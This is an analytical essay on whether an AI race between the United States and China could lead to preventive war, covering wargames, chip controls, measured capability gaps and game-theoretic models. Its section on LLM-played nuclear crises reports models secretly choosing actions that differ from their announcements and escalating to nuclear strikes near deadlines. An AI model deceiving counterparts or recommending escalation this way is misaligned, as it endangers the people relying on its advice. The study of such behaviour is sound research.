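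The follower has a larger part in Intelligence Rising, a game whose players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as technology companies competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. A race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers told Axios that this concern had been rising over time.

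This is the most direct evidence in these studies about a follower that fears the leader will move out of reach. Weak states have rarely attacked a stronger rival's nuclear programme. In the game, players in a comparable position sometimes did attack, because they expected the leader's next system to put it permanently out of reach. The game shows that people who think through an AI race from the losing side can come to consider attacking, and that this does not depend on one unusual player or a single script.

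It does not show how likely such an attack is. The word "sometimes" doesn't give a rate, and the facilitators were describing patterns they had noticed, without controlled comparisons to identify the causes. The game also assumes that a radically transformative system is within reach, which real officials would doubt. Players know that the game will end that day, so they do not have to govern a country after the attack. A dramatic last move may also appeal to them more than a decade of careful diplomacy.

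RAND's participants advised a country that still had many ways to compete, and many of their proposals made use of them. The governments that attacked in Intelligence Rising were falling behind. This is consistent with Copeland's theory that the danger of war is greatest when a declining state has run out of other ways to slow its decline, but the two exercises differ in too many other ways to test it.

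### Simulations in which language models play the leaders

Researchers can also give the leaders' roles to language models, which lets them run many long games and read the reasoning behind every move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival superpowers with nuclear weapons. Each pair of different models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises concerned matters such as territory, alliances, resources and the survival of a government, but none was about AI.

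On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score of up to 1,000, which the models did not see. Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons began at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes, which can destroy a country, began at 850. An accident sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

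#### What deadlines did

Twelve of the games had a deadline after which the outcome would be final, and nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The first two columns of figures below cover only games between different models.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
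| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It usually held back without one, using tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games, but it used them in every game with a deadline. The median score of its most violent move rose from 175, a show of nuclear force, to 900, which lies between a threat of strategic strikes and a final warning before them. Claude's median stayed at about 850 with or without a deadline. Gemini's behaviour varied widely throughout.

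On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude held almost all the territory it needed for total victory. In its written reasoning, it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and it predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2, which would lose if nothing changed, threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline against an opponent that had predicted only conventional fighting.

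GPT-5.2's position in these games resembles that of a follower who knows the date when the leader's advantage will become permanent. If real governments behaved the same way, a rival's long record of restraint would be poor evidence that it would stay restrained to the end. A public launch date for a decisive AI system might also be more dangerous than a vague expectation of one.

This conclusion is tentative for several reasons. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the crises, because he wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of comparing otherwise identical scenarios with and without them. The samples are also small, and GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against other models. Payne's account of the most extreme cases is also inconsistent. In the main text, he attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars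 to the accident rule, which escalated moves that were already nuclear, but in several footnotes he describes all-out war as the model's own choice. The main text identifies only one deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, which Gemini made on the fourth turn of a crisis about fear of a first strike.

#### What expected power shifts did

Some of the open-ended scenarios set a declining dominant power against a rising challenger. Payne reports that the aggressors in these games escalated faster and that the models reasoned about closing windows in every game. As the declining power, Claude often reasoned that giving way would invite challenges worldwide. On turn 40 of one game, it announced a show of nuclear force but secretly chose to threaten strategic strikes.

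The finding about windows is weaker than it looks because the instructions included a warning to the rising side that its opportunity might not come again, as Claude noted in its reasoning. The AI models repeated that logic, which is not evidence that they would have reached it themselves. The warning also gave the rising side a closing window of its own, whereas in the formal models a rising state gains by waiting.

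The models' actions are more informative, and they did not all respond to the shift in the same way. GPT-5.2 remained restrained in power-transition games against Claude, and lost. The prospect of decline did not lead it to escalate, but a fixed date did. This fits Levy's point that the preventive motive grows stronger as time runs short.

#### Models as stand-ins for people

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even the minor ones, in any of the 21 games. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Across 268 nuclear moves, the opponent responded by reducing its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

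Real governments often concede, as Chadefaux's examples of arms limits show, and the students in Tingley's experiment accepted many offers that they should have refused according to the model. A simulation whose players never concede will therefore produce more war than the real world. Payne thinks that training may have left the language models able to learn escalation but not surrender, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, because every game had a winner, even if it ended in all-out nuclear war. Real leaders have feared that they would lose such a war whatever happened to the enemy.

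Another difficulty is that language models' training text includes a great deal of writing about strategy. Payne observes that some of the models' reasoning could have come straight from Thomas Schelling's classic book on strategy. When the models act as power transition theory predicts, they may be reproducing the theory instead of providing independent support for it.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) put language models and human experts through the same war game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to adjust properly to differences between opponents. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson describe a war game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute.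 They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate, and that researchers should find out.

An AI model's decision to attack in a simulated crisis cannot yet stand in for a president's. Such simulations can suggest hypotheses to test on people, such as that a deadline matters more than a trend. They provide more direct evidence about the models themselves, which is useful because, as Payne notes, defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI to help with decisions in a crisis. A model that seems cautious when there is plenty of time could recommend nuclear strikes when a deadline approaches, and tests without a deadline would not reveal this.

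## The measured AI lead and how its holders have behaved

The leaders in the simulations knew who was ahead, and in some games they knew when the contest would end, but real governments know neither for certain. Published measures of the American lead in AI differ on its size and even on whether it is growing or shrinking, though commentators often assume that it is shrinking.

### The gap between the United States and China

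Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the US lead over China in AI has almost disappeared. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the report found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15%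 over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record.

By late November, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, from the three to six that the software maker Mozilla had estimated in September. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, the best Chinese model scored 47, 28% below the best American model's 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which put Chinese models slightly further behind, so part of the difference is not new.

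Percentages are the least informative of these figures because they depend on where a scale starts. Epoch sets its index's scale by giving one 2024 model a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, so the zero point is arbitrary. The table shows Epoch's scores for leading models released in November and December 2025.

| Model | Developer | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |
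| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 149.9 | 146.7–152.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

The top American score is nine points, or 6%, above the top Chinese score. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, nine points is nearly eight months of progress.

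The measured lead also depends on the month. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, two points behind Grok 4, which the American company xAI released that month. By December no Chinese model in the table had scored higher, while a Google model had reached 154. An official would have heard in July that the lead was vanishing and in December that it was growing fast.

### What a lag in months leaves out

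Most published figures give the time since the leader was where the follower is now, not the time the follower needs to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The 3.4-month figure is not an estimate of how long Z.ai would need to gain the other nine points.

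If both sides improve steadily, looking backwards and looking forwards give the same estimate of the lead. The two estimates differ most after the leader makes a sudden jump, which is also when a follower would be most alarmed.

Release dates also distort the measured lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. To account for this, the article adds its author's personal estimate of two months to Epoch's seven.

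### Open and closed models

Many figures compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag at about three months on average in October 2025. Epoch AI reported in May that the lag had averaged four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. Eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace, so these figures also understate how much progress the followers needed to catch up.

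The open-weight lag is only a rough guide to the gap between countries. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models, but Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and the American company OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found the gap almost twice as large on the private ones. If the same were true of Epoch's four-month figure, the gap would be closer to eight months. However, some private testers run Chinese models through outside companies that may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

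### The gap in hacking ability

Cyber attack is the military use with the most published testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suited a technically minded novice and the hardest an expert with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

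In the second kind of test, a model attacked a simulated network on its own. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks. The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025.

AISI cautioned that this might not last. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and its result did not show that open models would repeat them. Later tests support the caution. In October Epoch put GLM-5.3, the next Chinese model in the series, six to seven months behind. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier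 US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not carry out the hardest attacks on Google's Chrome browser. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

These tests differ too much to be combined into one series, but their results are consistent with a lag that shortened until early 2026 and then held steady or grew.

### The gap between companies

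Leads between the top American companies are much shorter. Epoch's record passed from OpenAI to Google on 31 March 2025 and back to OpenAI 16 days later. At the end of that year, the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within about four points of one another, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. The two jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 came from different companies. The leading company therefore has little reason to expect that it will still lead a few months later, although its unreleased models may give it a longer lead than outsiders can see.

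### Why the gap does not close or widen much

American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That estimate rests on little evidence. ChinaTalk puts the full benefit of following higher, because followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and learn which research ideas worked.

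If this is right, much of China's progress depends on America's. Copying can keep a follower close behind the leader but will not take it past. In Powell's model a constant lead gives neither side a reason to attack, and a lead of about half a year that fluctuates without a lasting trend is close to constant. The fear that China will soon overtake the United States is therefore harder to justify than the fear that it will keep up.

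The leader's own decisions may change this balance. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. Copiers can still see the steps a model takes when it writes and tests software, and resellers in China offer access through overseas accounts. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign to copy its models through 151 million exchanges.

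### Why months of lead are not military power

AISI's tests on simulated networks are far from real operations. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so a better score shows more skill only against an undefended target. AISI adds that its results don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

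A model that is behind can also be good enough for some attacks. In another test from October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The six-month lag may hardly matter to a spy agency breaking into ordinary computers, but it may be decisive against a hardened military network.

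If two countries have equally good models but one has 16 times the computing power, that country is stronger because it can run far more copies for longer. Lower prices help the follower. At advertised rates, one full attempt at AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse. These measures don't cover how fast an army puts a model into service, whether its officers trust it, or how well the enemy has prepared. The American atomic monopoly likewise made the United States seem able to do more in a war than it could.

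Officials may not be looking at test scores anyway. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks Americans keep finding new reasons for alarm even though China is always months behind on general tests, a pattern Van Evera would call a false window. One reason is China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's but does not make up for China's shortage of advanced chips. Another is scientists returning to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

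### How governments have defended the lead

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI hardware from China by restricting sales of AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. A year later it extended the limits to slower chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, had designed to fall just below them. In April 2025 the Trump administration also blocked a slower chip, the H20, but it then loosened the policy. It cleared the H20 again that summer, and in December it agreed to license exports of a much faster chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

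In November 2026 the administration tightened its policy again. Chinese companies that could not import certain chips had been renting them in other Asian countries. A new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide these companies with significant computing power. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. The rule also covers all shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes as an effort to stop smuggling. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) called the rule the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips.

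The chip restrictions are already having some visible effects. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed new models because it lacks chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which is what a follower would do if it expected the restrictions to last.

The rule came out on the day President Trump left for China, where he and Xi Jinping were to discuss AI. In September the two had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply that either government expects superintelligence in the stricter sense. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI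 cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control. The two governments had not yet settled the details of the warning channel that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

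The channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident with an AI system for an attack, which would reduce the risk of preemption. It does not address the commitment problem, because neither country has agreed to hold back any capability. Trump told the summit that the United States would not allow global rules that "control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI should not be a solo performance by one country, a position one would expect from the country that is behind. Chip exports remained in dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, although the leaders plan to meet again in December.

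### How companies treat a lead

Companies have been more explicit about how they would use a lead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version makes pausing depend on having a significant lead over competitors. Since leads between American companies last weeks or a few months, this condition may seldom be met, and a company in a close race would continue development.

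In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and gain perhaps a year or two to make AI safe. In the passages Qian quotes, he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants the largest possible lead, to give developers "breathing room".

A year or two is longer than nearly every estimate of the lead. The extra time would have to come from a wider lead, from an agreement with China, or from a follower that slows down when the leader does. Amodei's reasoning makes restrictions on China a condition for caution at home. Qian objects that if nobody can say how large a lead is enough, getting further ahead will always come first and the slowdown may never begin. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimates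 the lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts", though the same estimate could also be used to argue for using the lead to slow down.

A ChinaTalk article argues that a slowdown would use up less of the lead than Amodei fears. If copying American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold back each new model for six months longer, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to copy it. A cut in computing power might also use up little of the lead, because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so giving up half of American computing power would use up a little over three. This calculation is an illustration based on a rough estimate. The case for a slowdown also assumes that Chinese companies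 would not find ways to advance on their own once they had less to copy, and a government that feared falling behind would hesitate to rely on that.

### What the absence of attacks shows

Nobody has reported a government using force to keep an AI lead or to end a rival's. Those in the lead have stopped short of preventive war, instead denying rivals chips and model access, racing to stay ahead, or proposing to use their lead time to work on safety.

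This record is weak evidence that governments would never attack. Suppose one theory is that states will not fight over AI, and another is that they will fight only when they expect a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If no government expects that yet, both theories predict no attacks over AI so far. If each gives a 99% chance of no such attack from 2022 to 2026, then the absence of one does not change their relative odds.

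The conduct of both governments suggests that they did not expect such a shift soon. If they had, the American administration would hardly have licensed the H200 for sale to its main rival, and the two leaders would probably not have spent part of their summit on farm exports. But public behaviour can mislead, as it did while the United States secretly debated bombing China, and covert sabotage might also be kept from the public.

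The American atomic monopoly is better evidence of restraint than anything in the AI record, because officials then did expect a grave shift in power and still did not attack. The AI record adds a case of a follower under growing restriction. China has so far been able to get around the chip controls by renting data centres, copying models and making its own chips. The November rule and the new defences against copying make the first two harder. Copeland's theory implies that the danger would grow if China lost all three options.

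## Assessments of who would attack in an AI race, and how likely it is

No government has attacked over AI, so estimates of the risk rest on theory and older cases. Those written since late 2024 vary widely. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the highest come from proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the idea that great powers will deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The lowest come from RAND. Much of the disagreement is about what political leaders would believe.

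### War to keep a monopoly on AGI

The RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether governments might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. They do not judge whether AGI is technically close, only what would follow politically if rapid progress towards it continued. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and the newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables:

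1. the nature of the expected shift in power
2. how well different preventive strategies would work
3. what those strategies would cost
4. how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

The list is close to Levy's. It assesses the effectiveness and drawbacks of each strategy separately, so a government might reject bombing as too dangerous and still find sabotage worth trying. It also counts excessive demands by a stronger rival as conflict. A state that expects extortion therefore has a reason to act even if it does not expect an invasion.

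RAND considers the danger of an attack greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Each belief removes a reason to wait. For example, if leaders thought the loser could copy AGI within a few months, they would see being second as a temporary problem, much as Britain saw Germany's gains in the mid-1930s.

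Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios for how preventive pressure could turn into war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

This second finding directly concerns a leader whose advantage is shrinking. Before anyone has AGI, a seven-month lead means only that one country has somewhat better tools. If the leader then reaches AGI while the follower is still seven months behind, it has a monopoly that it expects to lose. Its officials would be in the position of American officials during the US nuclear monopoly after 1945, but they would have months to decide instead of four years.

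A state with a monopoly on AGI is probably more likely to attack than a follower. It could test its own system to see what it can do, while a follower would have to decide whether to go to war based on a forecast. It might also use AGI to plan the attack or weaken the enemy's response, which would reduce its own losses. A follower would be attacking a stronger opponent, which weaker states have rarely done.

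Other evidence suggests that the leader in an AI race is less likely to attack than the states behind it. A state with an AGI monopoly would have many peaceful ways to stay ahead, such as using AGI to speed up its research, and Copeland's theory implies that a state with such options does not need to fight. The United States did not attack during its atomic monopoly, even though it knew the monopoly would end. In the Intelligence Rising games, the governments that sometimes turned to military action were those falling behind.

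The comparison also depends on how likely each situation is to arise. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a country will hold an AGI monopoly long enough to want to defend it, and a 5% chance that it would then attack. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that a follower will come to fear a rival's monopoly, and a 1% chance that it would then attack. The monopolist is five times as likely to attack once it is in that position, but the overall risk of an attack is 0.5% in both cases.

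### A follower that expects to lose for good

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on the follower. They are replying to people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. These advocates assume that superintelligence would give the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

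Superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage only if it improved military capability in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A rational and well-informed China or Russia would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. It would have to attack before the project was finished, because afterwards it could no longer deter the United States.

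Katzke and Futerman expect the attacker to consider a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, because an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for it as losing the race. It could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and might hope that the United States would also want to avoid escalation. They call this attack preemptive, but by the usual definitions it would be preventive.

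They allow three exceptions. Adversaries might not understand how important superintelligence is, although the case for racing assumes they do. The leader might keep its project secret, which would be very hard at the scale required. Or adversaries might believe they could win the race themselves, in which case the leader could not be confident of winning.

The last exception fits the present situation fairly well. Chinese models trail American ones by months and China still has ways around the chip controls, so its officials have reason to hope they can keep up. On this argument, a wider gap would make an attack by the follower more likely. It would also make an attack by a leader defending a monopoly less likely, because the follower would take longer to end that monopoly. Chip restrictions and other measures that lengthen the American lead might therefore raise the danger of a Chinese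 attack while lowering the danger of an American one.

The argument is weakest where it requires the leap in capability to be both sudden and foreseen. A gradual gain would not be decisive, but a follower facing a sudden leap would have to attack before seeing any evidence of it, relying on a prediction that many experts reject. Katzke and Futerman show that someone who believes their two assumptions should expect a race to be very dangerous, but they neither claim that the assumptions are true nor forecast an attack.

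### What leaders would have to believe

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a more direct forecast by applying Fearon's explanations of war to superintelligence. Delaney argues that private information about a rival's AI is the smaller problem, and that spies inside the leading project would reduce it.

The commitment problem is worse. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, which gives it some reason to keep its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these penalties, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend entirely on its goodwill. Delaney thinks rivals could therefore have a strong self-interested case for attacking first. They would much rather accept the leader's superintelligence than risk nuclear war if the leader could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the wealth.

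Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country alone in developing superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because hardly any of the weapons people imagine could reliably destroy a nuclear arsenal. In the worked example from the formal models, the declining side attacked if it thought its rival's AI programme had more than a 40% chance of success. Delaney's estimate would put a government above that threshold, and the reader's would put it far below.

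Fearon himself is sceptical. In his chapter in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armies adapt to one another, so even a perfect intelligence would have few chances of an easy strategic victory. If policymakers accept these arguments, they will have less reason to race.

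These arguments concern what AI could do, but the risk of an attack depends on what leaders expect. Another of Delaney's readers expects superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread slowly, as those of computers did. Governments might then never become as alarmed as Delaney's argument requires.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that leaders would be alarmed. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical. They add that an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

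They do not rule it out, though. A government might risk nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems in a rapidly accelerating cycle. The Cuban precedent supports only part of this, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike even after seeing aerial photographs of the missiles.

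An intelligence explosion on a company's servers would be much harder to see from abroad. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that existing measurements are often wrong. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay criticising MAIM, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The follower would therefore probably lack the evidence most likely to provoke it. The leader would have that evidence about its own systems, which supports Burdette and Demelash's ranking.

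| Assessment | Who might attack | What leaders would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Burdette and Demelash | More likely a state with an AGI monopoly than a follower | AGI brings explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage |
| Katzke and Futerman | The follower | The leader's superintelligence will suddenly undermine nuclear deterrence |
| Delaney | Rivals of the country closest to superintelligence | That country will gain a decisive advantage, and nothing will bind it afterwards |
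| Rendall and colleagues | Either superpower, but with strong reasons for both to hold back | The rival is close to a decisive advantage |

Telling leaders about powerful AI could be dangerous. Import AI describes a trap for people who advise governments. They want officials to understand how much AI might change, but officials who are convinced have more reason to attack. In RAND's exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. But keeping officials ignorant is risky too. According to Rendall and colleagues, the disbelief that makes preventive war less likely may also lead states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control.

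### War over Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues also describe a more indirect way an AI race could lead to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. An AI race would add to the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Taiwan may be the most plausible place for competition over AI to contribute to a war between great powers, because leaders would only have to believe that chips matter, without believing in superintelligence. A war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would probably hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, since the United States already restricts China's access to the best chips. That would give a Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind less reason to avoid such a war, and it would give the American government another reason to defend the island.

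AI would be only one of several motives for a Chinese attack on Taiwan, since China's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry. A low estimate of the chance of preventive war over AGI therefore does not cover every war an AI race might help to cause. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they recommend that the United States avoid provoking it to do so.

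### Two game models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would do better if they cooperated than if they sabotaged each other, and cooperation would produce the most economic growth. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

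Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the competition less stable. Repeated play may do so for the same reason as in Tingley's experiment, where a longer future made falling behind more harmful.

The outlook improves when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and misaligned AI, because these could create conditions for cooperation. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Each figure is one country's payoff, and "compete" stands for any hostile choice, such as sabotage.

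| Shared danger | This country's choice | Rival cooperates | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| None | Compete | 4 | 1 |
| Both lose 2 if either competes | Cooperate | 3 | −2 |
| Both lose 2 if either competes | Compete | 2 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, competing is always better by 1. With it, a country does better to cooperate if its rival will, and to compete if its rival will not. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence. They propose a way for each side to verify that the other is not racing. They argue this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That is doubtful at the moment, because private companies train the most advanced models in commercial data centres and sell them to the public.

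The last column of the table also shows a much bleaker result if the rival is certain to compete. The loss of 2 then occurs whatever this country does, so competing is better by 1, as it was without the danger. It would still be better by 1 if the loss were 200.

### Deploying too early

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a model on this logic. Two states compete to deploy AGI, but neither attacks the other. "Preemption" in the title has its economic meaning of acting before a competitor does. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and the first state to deploy it gains V. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer a catastrophic loss D.

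Suppose that the loser gets no share of the gains. The state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the other can expect −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a rational state deploys AGI even though its expected payoff is negative.

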